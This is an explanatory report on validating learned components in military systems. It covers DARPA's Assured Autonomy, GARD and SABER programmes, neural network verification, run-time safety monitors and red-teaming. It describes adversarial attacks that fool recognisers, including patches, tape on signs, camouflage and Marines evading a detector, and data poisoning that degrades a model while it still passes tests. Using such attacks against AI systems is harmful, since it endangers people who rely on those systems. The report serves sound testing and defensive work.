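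DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of those the Air Force has converted under a programme called VENOM. A kit connects the agent to the flight controls and sensors without altering the jet's core software, so testers should still be able to rely on earlier tests of that software. The pilot can turn the agent on or off with a switch. DARPA did not report the number of flights or any results. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing AIR, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

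More aircraft will shorten the testing. Ten F-16s each flying twice a week would complete 2,995 flights in about three years. But engineers would have to stop changing the software for those three years, and AIR's purpose is to improve it quickly.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The aircraft most likely to use this work are the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. General Atomics and Anduril build prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A respectively. In February 2026 General Atomics announced a semi-autonomous flight of the YFQ-42A using another company's autonomy software, according to Chip.pl's *Miał chronić myśliwce, a rozbił się przed pierwszą misją* (2026).

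A YFQ-42A was lost in a crash shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, but nobody was hurt. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that General Atomics found the autopilot had made an error in a calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software and resumed flying. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design for this aircraft.

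Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned component was at fault. The error seems to have been in the kind of calculation that engineers have programmed for decades, and they could trace and correct it. It still matters for validating an agent, because an agent's commands reach the aircraft through software like this, so even a perfect agent would have crashed.

Newdick (2026) reports in *Anduril's YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* that Anduril's aircraft had flown with the fighters, but that a true demonstration of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working as a team was still to come. In September 2026 the Air Force was preparing to test the collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) and their autonomy software in an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

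The YFQ-42A later fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target over the Mojave Desert, Stassis (2026) reported on 1 December in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*. Such a test can show that the missile leaves the bay safely, which engineers need to know early, but it is weak evidence that the YFQ-42A can find and identify a real aircraft.

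A CCA also has no safety pilot. Someone on the ground or in a nearby fighter can supervise it, but Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued in 2023 that combat would be too fast for this to help much. People could watch what the AI was doing, he said, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". On the X-62A, an unnecessary takeover made the team lose one test point. If Kendall is right, a human takeover in combat could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and only other software on board a CCA could take over fast enough to prevent a collision.

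## Assured Autonomy: proofs and monitors for learned components

In August 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme to assure the safety of vehicles with learned components. Its teams worked on mathematical proofs that a component will behave acceptably over a range of inputs, including untested ones. They also developed software that monitors a vehicle in use and can trigger a safe response when something goes wrong. Route Fifty's *Self-improvement for autonomous systems* (2017) describes the launch, at which DARPA asked for tools to use both during design and after a system entered service.

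### Aims and test vehicles

According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* programme page, engineers had previously assured safety by following strict design standards and testing the finished system. Most of those standards assume that a person is in control, and that the software stops learning once it enters service. DARPA instead wanted "continual assurance", in which engineers would make a provisional safety case during design, then keep checking and updating it while the system was in use. The jammers described earlier would need this because they learn during a mission, but DARPA's definition of a learning-enabled component also covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

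The programme's first phase lasted 18 months and had ended by January 2020. Space Daily's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes demonstrations on three vehicles, using tasks that did not involve weapons.

| Vehicle | Evaluation team | Developers | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft on the ground | Boeing | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT | Follow a runway centreline and avoid obstacles |
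| Polaris MRZR, a light military vehicle | US Army Ground Vehicle Systems Center | HRL Laboratories | Drive a planned path around obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Northrop Grumman | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania | Inspect a structure on the seabed without a map |

Other teams included one at the research institute SRI, which gives its share of the funding as $2.02 million in *ALES in Assured Autonomy (DARPA)*. Sandeep Neema, the programme manager, said after the first phase that important work remained before the technology could go into real use. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) still listed the programme in May 2022, in *Assured Autonomy* (2022).

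### A proof by hand

Formal verification checks a whole region of inputs at once, whereas a test checks one input at a time. An engineer states a property that should hold across the region, writes the network as a set of mathematical constraints, and adds a constraint that the property fails. A program called a solver then searches for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds some, they describe an input for which the property fails. If it proves that there are none, the property holds for every input in the region.

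Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a taxiing aircraft (the network is invented). Its input x is the aircraft's position along a 300-metre taxiway, in hundreds of metres, so x lies between 0 and 3. It has two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2 − x)

and its output is the speed y = h₁ + h₂, in metres per second. Most image networks use units like these, known as rectified linear units or ReLUs. A ReLU is on when the number inside it is positive, and it passes that number along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

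The aircraft must never reach 3 metres per second, so the solver looks for an x between 0 and 3 that makes y at least 3. A quick estimate doesn't settle the question. Each unit can output up to 2, so the speed cannot exceed 4, but this ignores the fact that the two units never reach 2 at the same position. The solver therefore splits the problem according to which units are on:

| h₁ | h₂ | Positions | Speed y | Highest speed |
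|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 0 to 1 | 2 − x | 2 |
| On | On | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| On | Off | 2 to 3 | x − 1 | 2 |
| Off | Off | None | – | – |

Within each row, the network's output is a straight line, so its maximum is easy to find. These maxima prove that the speed never exceeds 2 at any position on the taxiway.

Suppose the aircraft must also keep moving at 1.2 metres per second or faster. A tester who tries positions 0, 0.5, 2.5 and 3 measures speeds of 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, and approves the network. The solver searches for a speed below 1.2 and finds one in the second row, for example at x = 1.5, where the aircraft slows to 1 metre per second.

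Two units give four cases, and n units give 2ⁿ. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to try. But a solver can often skip most of them. In the example, if h₁ is off, x is at most 1, so 2 − x is at least 1 and h₂ has to be on. The solver can therefore skip the case where both are off.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a size that raised concerns about using it on certified aircraft computers. In a prototype, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. The five inputs describe the distance, direction and speeds of the two aircraft, and the five outputs score the possible advice: clear of conflict,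 or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

Developers had tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that this could not rule out faults between the tested points, and wrote a solver to look for them. Specialised verifiers at the time could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. The new solver lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts other values. It splits a unit into on and off cases only after five attempts at repair. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

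The solver proved that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with another aircraft directly ahead, on all 42 networks it tried. The two properties of this kind each took between 5 and 11 minutes per network on average. A property about distant, slower aircraft took nearly three hours per network, and the solver ran out of time on 4 of the 45. The hardest proof took 50 hours.

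It also found violations. After 11 hours, it found an input for which one network's advice was inconsistent with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property, which failed on 35 networks, was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slower. The developers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. In that case the requirement was wrong, and a proof can show only that a network meets the requirement an engineer wrote.

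The proofs had two other limits. Katz and colleagues used ordinary computer arithmetic for speed, and although they checked the rounding errors, they could not guarantee that none had affected a result. The properties also concern only the advice, so engineers would need to add a model of how both aircraft move to show that following it prevents a collision.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers are now much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on problems from many fields. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about whether the ACAS Xu networks satisfied a given property. Three tools answered all of them, proving that the property held in 139 cases and finding violations in the other 47.

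For larger networks, size is a poor guide to difficulty. The winning tool settled all 18 questions about the largest network in the competition, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these questions allowed only a single pixel to change. It settled only 62.5% of the questions about two vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each. Those questions allowed every pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range. The proposers had left out the easiest questions, so the percentage understates how well the tool does on typical images.

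The transformers were shrunk to make verification feasible, and the two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A proof that small changes to an image don't alter a network's answer can be valid even when the answer is wrong, so engineers need accuracy tests as well.

Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers included 50 problems in which the property was known to fail but the violation was hard to find. The winning tool found all 50 violations, but two other tools reported 12 and 18 of these false properties as proved. Because of rounding, some violations also appeared on one type of hardware but not another, the same problem Lockheed Martin's developers had with their dogfighting agent. A proof about the mathematical network may therefore not hold exactly for the network on the aircraft's processor.

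VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* site gives July 2026 as the date of the next contest.

### Boeing's runway network

The ACAS Xu inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "directly ahead" as a range of angles. But nobody can list the combinations of pixel values in a camera image that show a runway on a sunny afternoon, so a solver has no region of inputs to search.

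TaxiNet is an experimental system that Boeing built for Assured Autonomy. A camera on the aircraft's right wing looks forward along the runway. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

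In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues used a flight simulator to search for failures instead of attempting a proof. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Boeing supplied the network without telling the Berkeley researchers which images had been used to train it, so they could not tailor their first search to known gaps in the training images.

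Some runs began up to 8 metres off the centreline, so the researchers gave the aircraft 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement only 55% of the time, and in 9% it left the runway.

The researchers plotted the results against each condition and found several causes of poor performance. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. About 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings, the aircraft veered off. The network also did badly on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved across the picture at those times and suspected it was causing the errors. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations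 disappeared.

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, they repeated the failed runs but gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network's estimates.

The researchers retrained the network in three ways, each time with the same number of images as Boeing had used.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
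|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with extra images of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the failures linked to the time of day and the clouds. The extra images of the crossing improved performance there, although the aircraft still typically strayed several metres. Performance on the rest of the runway got worse. In a separate experiment, the researchers added images of the crossing to the second set in the table and trained the network further. Its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. A team that had tested only at the crossing could have missed the new failures elsewhere.

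Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a prototype Boeing did not intend to deploy. The improvement may also be smaller on a real runway. The new training images and the test runs came from the same simulator, and the first retrained version was trained on the same mixture of conditions as the tests, while the original network may have been trained on a different one. Part of the gain could therefore come from training data that matched the tests more closely.

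To attempt a proof for the camera network in a similar taxiing system, researchers attached a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A solver can search all values of these four numbers. In the 2025 competition, six of the seven tools settled all 60 questions about the combined network. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it never draws the aircraft's shadow, they don't cover sunny afternoons when the shadow is visible.

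### Run-time assurance

If engineers cannot prove that a learned component is safe, they can still prevent it from taking the vehicle into danger. In run-time assurance, a monitor checks the vehicle's state many times a second. A switching rule keeps the learned component in control while the safety margin is large enough, and otherwise switches control to a simpler fallback controller. The X-62A's safety limits worked in much the same way.

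The safety argument starts from a set of states, R, from which the fallback controller can always keep the vehicle safe. Before each learned command takes effect, the monitor calculates the worst state the vehicle could reach by the next check. If that state is in R, the monitor allows the command; otherwise, the fallback takes over. A vehicle that starts in R is therefore still in R at the next check and, by the same reasoning, at every later one. The argument doesn't depend on how the learned component chooses its commands, even if it chooses them at random, so it works as well for a network with 138 million parameters as for one with 300 units.

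Suppose an aircraft is taxiing towards a parked truck at 10 metres per second (the figures are invented). The fallback is to brake at 2 metres per second squared. The monitor checks twice a second, and the learned component can accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared. Before the next check, the aircraft could travel 5.1 metres and reach 10.5 metres per second. It would then need 10.5²/(2 × 2), or about 27.6 metres, to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to braking when the truck is about 33 metres away.

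On a wet surface the brakes may be only half as effective. If the monitor still uses the dry-surface braking figure, the aircraft can hit the truck at over 7 metres per second even if every part of the software works as designed. The worst-case calculation has to include everything that can reduce the margin, such as wet ground, a slow computer or a truck that starts to move. Engineers can use a larger margin, but the fallback then takes over from the learned component more often.

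The monitor also needs reliable information. If it took the aircraft's position from TaxiNet's network, a shadow that caused an error in the network's estimate would cause the same error in the monitor. A satellite-navigation receiver would be a better source because shadows do not affect it.

In Boeing's live demonstration, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers obscured the camera feed or added noise, the software stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely. Space Daily doesn't report how many times they tried this or how often the monitor missed a problem. Those figures matter because detecting an unfamiliar image is a recognition task with its own misses and false alarms, whereas measuring the distance to a truck is simpler and engineers can put a firm limit on the error.

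Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but on an active runway it could leave the aircraft in the path of one that is landing. Even during taxiing, the set R depends on where the aircraft is and what is nearby.

### Lawful targets and safe fallbacks

Boeing could state its requirement as a limit on one number. The equivalent for a weapon would be that it attacks only lawful targets, but there is no agreed way to state that formally.

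Engineers can prove narrower properties. For example, they might use a verifier to show that no small change in the brightness of a particular radar image alters the launcher recogniser's answer. The proof would not cover a camouflage net or a set of fuel drums, which can change many pixels by a large amount.

Whether a target is lawful may also depend on facts that are not in the image. A truck carrying ammunition and an identical truck carrying refugees can produce the same radar image. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, so it cannot attack one truck and spare the other. Better training cannot change this unless the weapon has another source of information.

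Choosing a fallback is also difficult. Before a weapon is released, the simplest fallback is to hold fire, which protects anyone the recogniser has mistaken for a target. But a missile already in flight cannot stop and wait. It might destroy itself, or turn towards empty ground if any is within reach, though it loses the option of turning away as it nears the target. If a ship under attack holds fire, the incoming missile may sink it. When every available action could kill someone, engineers must decide which risks are acceptable before they can define a safe set R.

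A supporter of these weapons could reply that nobody needs to turn the whole law of war into mathematics. A commander can make the legal judgement beforehand and give the weapon limits on place, time and class of target. Engineers can specify these limits, and a monitor can block any attack that would break them.

This reply is strong for limits on place and time, which a weapon can measure with a navigation receiver and a clock. Such limits can also prevent a great deal of harm. The recogniser in the TRACE example wrongly flagged about 20 vehicles in an area with 2,000. If the commander confines the weapon to a stretch of road with 100 vehicles, the recogniser will wrongly flag about one. But the monitor needs protection against an opponent who jams or fakes the navigation signals, and a bus can drive into the area after the commander has approved the area.

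Limits on the class of target are only as reliable as the weapon's ability to recognise that class. Some classes can be defined by measurements. For example, a drone that attacks radars, like the Israeli Harpy described earlier, can check the frequency and timing of the pulses it receives against limits that engineers specify. For a missile launcher, the check relies on the recogniser. Engineers could prove that the weapon attacks only when the recogniser reports a launcher, but if the recogniser mistakes a bus for a launcher, the weapon can attack the bus without breaking the rule.

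Verified limits restrict where and when a weapon can make a mistake. They are worth having as long as nobody treats them as proof that the weapon chooses its targets correctly. Testing is still needed to measure how often it makes mistakes within those limits.

### AI Quantified

In 2024 DARPA announced a more ambitious programme, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), which seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI models can do. It covers models far larger than those in Assured Autonomy, such as chatbots. DARPA (2024) pointed out that current evaluations resemble quizzes, and that slightly rewording a question can produce a completely different answer. DARPA wrote in its solicitation that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist".

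Statistics already provides one kind of guarantee. If a recogniser gets a fraction a of n independent test images right, then with 95% confidence its true accuracy on images of the same kind is at least

a − √(ln 20 / 2n)

The launcher recogniser in the first example scored 94.2% on 2,000 images, so the formula puts its accuracy above 91.4%. But the formula applies only to the mixture of images in the test, so it could not predict the drop to 63.8% in the forest. DARPA wants guarantees that extend to cases unlike those in the test, which requires some theory of how performance changes between kinds of case.

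AIQ is testing whether such a theory is possible. Some teams develop the mathematics and others check it against real models at scale, according to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announces a $3.7 million contract for the software company to lead the programme's testing and evaluation.

Patrick Shafto, who leads AIQ, planned to review its first year in a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. He wrote in the abstract that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". That is a fair description of large models that work with images or language, including any that would have to recognise a target. But it is too pessimistic for small networks like those in ACAS Xu, where engineers can describe the inputs with a few physical measurements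 and prove useful properties in minutes.

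## GARD and SABER: testing against an opponent

The failure rates worked out earlier for flights and jammers apply only if the trials are a fair sample of real use, and an opponent tries to make real use differ from the trials. If a recogniser fails on one kind of camouflage net, the opponent has good reason to put that net on all its launchers, however rarely it appeared in testing.

DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. It announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences against adversarial inputs, which are objects or signals that an opponent creates to make a learning system err. SABER, which it opened to proposals in March 2025, pays specialists to attack military vehicles and drones in field exercises.

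### Average-case and worst-case error

Suppose that a condition c occurs with probability p(c), and that a recogniser's error rate in that condition is e(c). Its average-case error is

Σ p(c) e(c)

and its worst-case error is

max e(c)

where the maximum covers every condition the opponent can bring about.

Suppose testers compare two recognisers in 20 equally likely conditions (the numbers are invented). Recogniser A is wrong 2% of the time in 19 of them and 90% of the time in the twentieth, where a certain net covers the target, so its average error is 6.4%. Recogniser B is wrong 10% of the time in all 20. A is the better choice if conditions arise by chance, but an opponent who has the net can use it every time, which raises A's error to 90% and leaves B's at 10%.

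Random testing is a poor way to find such a net, which the opponent has to find only once. If the net accounts for one condition in 1,000 and testers draw 500 conditions at random, they have a 61% chance of never encountering it.

The difference between random and deliberate changes can be just as large within a single image. Suppose a simple recogniser adds up evidence from 10,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the score up or down by 0.001. If sensor noise changes every pixel at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If an opponent chooses the direction of every change, the score moves by 10. Noise would almost never cause an error in a recogniser with a margin of 2 between "launcher" and "truck", but an opponent could cause one every time.

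Worst-case error means little without a list of what the opponent can do. If the list includes painting over the camera lens, every recogniser has a worst-case error of 100%.

Testers can also search for bad conditions. *White paper* (2026), on the transfer of civilian research to defence, describes OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches simulated drives for cases where automated emergency braking fails. The paper proposes using the same search to test a drone's navigation or target recognition by varying jamming or false signals. This is still a proposal, but it would be much cheaper than finding the failures in the field.

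### GARD and the defences that failed

When DARPA announced GARD, it cited an experiment in which visual changes to a stop sign caused a self-driving car's software to classify it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person could still read the stop sign easily.

Researchers had already proposed dozens of defences against such attacks. *DARPA aims to develop defenses to thwart attempts to deceive machine learning* (Iriarte, 2019) reports that these were built to stop specific attacks and, in tests, remained vulnerable to others. DARPA thought the field had become "increasingly pessimistic" because defences seemed harder to develop than attacks (quoted in Route Fifty, *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense*, 2019).

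A defence can work against the attack it was tested on and still fail against one designed to get around it. Suppose an attack that adds a fine pattern to images cuts a recogniser's accuracy from 95% to 10%. A team adds a filter that blurs fine patterns, repeats the attack, and correctly reports that accuracy against that attack is back up to 85%. Another team, knowing about the filter, designs a coarser pattern that survives the blurring, and accuracy drops to 10% again.

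The highest error testers find is only a lower bound on the worst case, however many attacks they try. A verifier's proof, like those for the collision-avoidance networks, gives an upper bound, but only for the input changes it covers. For most recognisers, the two bounds are far apart.

GARD was meant to replace defences against single attacks with defences against broad categories of attack, and to develop a theory of why machine-learning software is vulnerable. Intel led one team, with the Georgia Institute of Technology, on a four-year contract. The programme also set out to improve the tests, since DARPA criticises existing evaluations on its *GARD* programme page for using simplistic measures that may have little to do with security.

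Its clearest product is a set of shared tools, which DARPA (2021) released to the public in December of that year:

- Armory is a virtual testbed for running the same evaluation repeatedly on different defences.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox lets developers try attacks and defences on their own models.
- APRICOT is a dataset for studying how well adversarial patches (printed patterns that mislead object detectors) work in real scenes.
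- Google's Self-Study repository contains "test dummies", each built on a common idea for a defence.

These make it harder for a team to test its own defence against only a weak attack. But DARPA's programme page gives no figures for how well GARD's defences worked, and it still describes defences generally as effective only against particular attacks.

According to MeriTalk, Bruce Draper, who managed GARD after its first years, compared this openness with cryptography. Cryptographers publish their methods, let everyone attack them, and trust the ones that survive. The comparison works for general research on defences but is harder to apply to a particular weapon, because an army that publishes its launcher recogniser gives the enemy unlimited practice against it.

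Keeping the recogniser secret may not prevent this either. Developers often start from a public model and retrain part of it on military images. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, argue that an opponent can download the same public model and look for weaknesses, many of which are likely to survive in the military version because retraining changes only a small part of the network. They suggest fielding several different models for the same task, so that one weakness doesn't affect them all. This would cost more, and testers would have to validate every model.

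Adversarial training is a common defence in which developers create misleading examples, label them correctly and add them to the training set. Lewis, Cai and Bullard (2020), in *Adversarial training on SAR images*, tried it to help networks trained on simulated radar images of vehicles recognise vehicles in measured ones. They altered stored images, but an opponent cannot edit the pixels in an American radar. He has to produce the same effect with metal, netting or a transmitter, without controlling the direction from which the radar views the target.

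### Eight Marines and a robot

An opponent may not need to calculate anything to fool a detection system. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a DARPA robot with software for detecting people. According to Business Insider, the DARPA team spent six days training the robot with a group of Marines. The Marines then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it without being detected.

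All eight Marines evaded the camera, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box and could be heard giggling. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. The software failed to detect them because it had learned to recognise people walking.

Eight attempts are enough to show that the detector didn't work, although they would be far too few to show that it did. The formula used for the X-62A flights gives an upper bound of 31% on its detection rate after eight evasions in eight attempts. The real bound is somewhat higher, because the pairs who moved together were not independent trials, but no reasonable correction for this would raise it to an acceptable rate for a sentry facing these Marines.

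The story is an anecdote rather than a test report, and both press accounts rely on Scharre's book, so they don't confirm it independently. Unlike most enemies, the Marines had also been with the robot throughout its training, so they probably had a good idea of which movements that training had not covered.

The failure is distribution shift, as in the Air Force trial of 2021, except that here people caused it on purpose. A tester who drew test cases at random from the ways people normally approach a traffic circle would not have included a somersault.

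### Why laboratory attacks are a poor guide

Before SABER, researchers had found many ways to mislead learned software, but mostly in laboratories. According to DARPA's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), much of this work unrealistically assumed that the attacker had full access to the model's parameters and could control exactly what the model received as input.

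On a battlefield, a printed patch has to work from a moving vehicle at an unknown distance and angle, through glare and bad weather, and after the sensor has processed the image. The attacker may also not know which model he is attacking. DARPA therefore treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do, and considers it an open question how close real attacks come to that bound.

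Laboratory tests can also underestimate the danger because they usually cover only the model, while an opponent could interfere with the sensors, the data links, the store of training images or the system that delivers updates. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that testing had been "overly focused on the model" (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*). Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) make the same complaint in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* about tests of generative AI such as chatbots, which SABER does not cover.

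### How SABER's exercises work

A red team is a group that plays the enemy in a test. On SABER's red team, contractors develop the attacks and government specialists carry them out. Other groups supply the systems the team attacks, which are supposed to be close to military use.

DARPA planned two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down an uncrewed ground vehicle driving itself across country. In the other, it tries to make small helicopter-like drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise contains four experiments lasting about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, which provides a baseline.

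The red team must gain access itself, without being given passwords or a planted weakness. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the experiments will also vary how much the team knows about the model, from almost nothing to everything. Comparing the results would show how much protection comes from keeping the model secret, which is little if attacks work nearly as well without inside knowledge.

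The attacks must work through the learned components. Breaking into a vehicle's computer to mislead its vision software counts, but taking over the steering directly does not, because that would work on any vehicle with a computer. The red team also has to deal with several sensors at once, and a pattern that misleads a camera may not affect a laser scanner.

DARPA scores the red team with the formula

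1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, and T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise 10% above the baseline by the third month, 20% by the sixth and 40% by the ninth.

Counting time and cost is sensible, since an attack that takes a month to prepare is of little use against a vehicle that arrives tomorrow. But a single score can hide how much the attack slows the vehicle, which is what testers most need to know. Suppose the weights are equal and the baseline attack has P = 0.8, T = 0.7 and C = 0.6, which gives a score of 1.43. The red team reaches its 40% target, a score of 2, if it cuts the vehicle to 20% of its normal speed without changing T or C. It also reaches 2 if the vehicle still drives at 80% of its normal speed but T falls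 to 0.4 and C to 0.3. An army deciding whether to field the vehicle would want to see the three numbers separately.

A rising score is also weak evidence that the new tools caused the improvement, because some of the gain may come from practice. By the last experiment, the red team will have spent months with the same kind of vehicle. Comparing it with a second team that had the same practice but only the old tools would separate the two effects.

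For weapons, the larger omission is that the mission failure rate does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A strike drone that loses its target and flies home adds as much to the rate as one that attacks a bus.

SABER does not develop defences, although the red team will tell the systems' developers what it found.

### What SABER has reported by late 2026

Three contracts are public. Lockheed Martin's is worth $4.7 million, according to the contract tracker BidPulsar. BAE Systems' is worth $3.9 million, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award to develop physical attacks.

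HigherGov (2026) lists BAE's contract as running from February 2026 to January 2028. If the programme's 24 months also began in February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise should run from June 2026 to February 2027, with experiments in June, August, November and February. The drones would follow from March 2027.

DARPA does not appear to have published results from any of these experiments. Much of the work is classified Secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of results is not evidence that the attacks failed. Without published results, the best public assessment is still DARPA's *SABER* programme page, which states that these attacks have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings and that the risks remain largely unknown.

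Development of the vehicles has continued in the meantime. A bidder's question in the FAQ assumes that the ground vehicle will come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA's answer doesn't correct this. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* describes four RACER vehicles searching a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, for simulated enemies. The vehicles moved and detected targets by themselves, and a person had to approve each engagement. Testers considered them ready for deployment, but the article mentions no attempt to deceive their sensors.

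### Camouflage or computation

Some people would conclude from the Marines example that cardboard boxes and decoys matter more than any attack an opponent could compute. The Lincoln Laboratory radar tests described earlier support this view. Radar camouflage and a tank's fuel drums both caused many failures, although neither was designed to exploit a particular algorithm. DARPA, which would be expected to know of a computed attack that had worked in the field, wrote in 2025 that there had been no practical demonstration of one.

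But the two are less distinct than they look. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) uses a decoy and camouflage to illustrate physical attacks on an infrared target recogniser. TechSpot's *DARPA taps Intel and Georgia Tech to pioneer a machine learning* reports that researchers at the security company McAfee got a Tesla to drive 50 mph over the limit by putting a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed sign. Finding such a weakness can take skill, but anyone can then exploit it with a strip of cheap tape.

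Such a discovery is more valuable to an opponent when many drones share the same software. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 2% chance of missing a target, about 20 will miss it. But if they all use the same network, an opponent who finds a pattern that reliably misleads it may cause all 1,000 to miss.

A test programme with limited money should probably try cheap tricks first. They need no access to the software, soldiers already know how to use them, and a few inventive Marines can try dozens in a week. SABER could settle whether this is the right order if its red team tried ordinary nets and decoys against the same vehicles as its computed attacks and published the comparison.

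Tampering with training data needs separate attention even if it is rare. The SABER solicitation gives the example of an attacker who gets into a store of training images and alters them so that the model does badly in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. Testers can add a newly discovered camouflage net to the next test, but a model trained on altered images could pass that test too, so testers also have to check where the images came from and who could have changed them.

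## Directive 3000.09: the rule that requires validation

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Patriot's software followed rules written by programmers, so the shootdowns show that an automated weapon can go wrong even without machine learning. The Pentagon now calls such mistakes "unintended engagements". Its main rule for preventing them in autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023.

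### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The first aircraft was a British Tornado GR4 bomber crewed by Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A battery protecting an airfield in northern Kuwait fired on it on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, though other accounts give 22 March. A Patriot later shot down a US Navy F/A-18C Hornet.

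The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The Tornado was probably the one classified as an anti-radiation missile. US Central Command found that the Tornado's attackers had fired "in perceived self-defense", according to Aviation Week's *Aerospace Daily & Defense Report*, and the batteries' only self-defence role was against anti-radiation missiles.

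The crew at a Patriot control station sees icons that show how the computer has classified each object, according to MIT Technology Review. The system also sends a coded radio challenge, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If no answer comes, the object may be hostile, or the equipment at either end may have failed. The crew that fired on the Tornado had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

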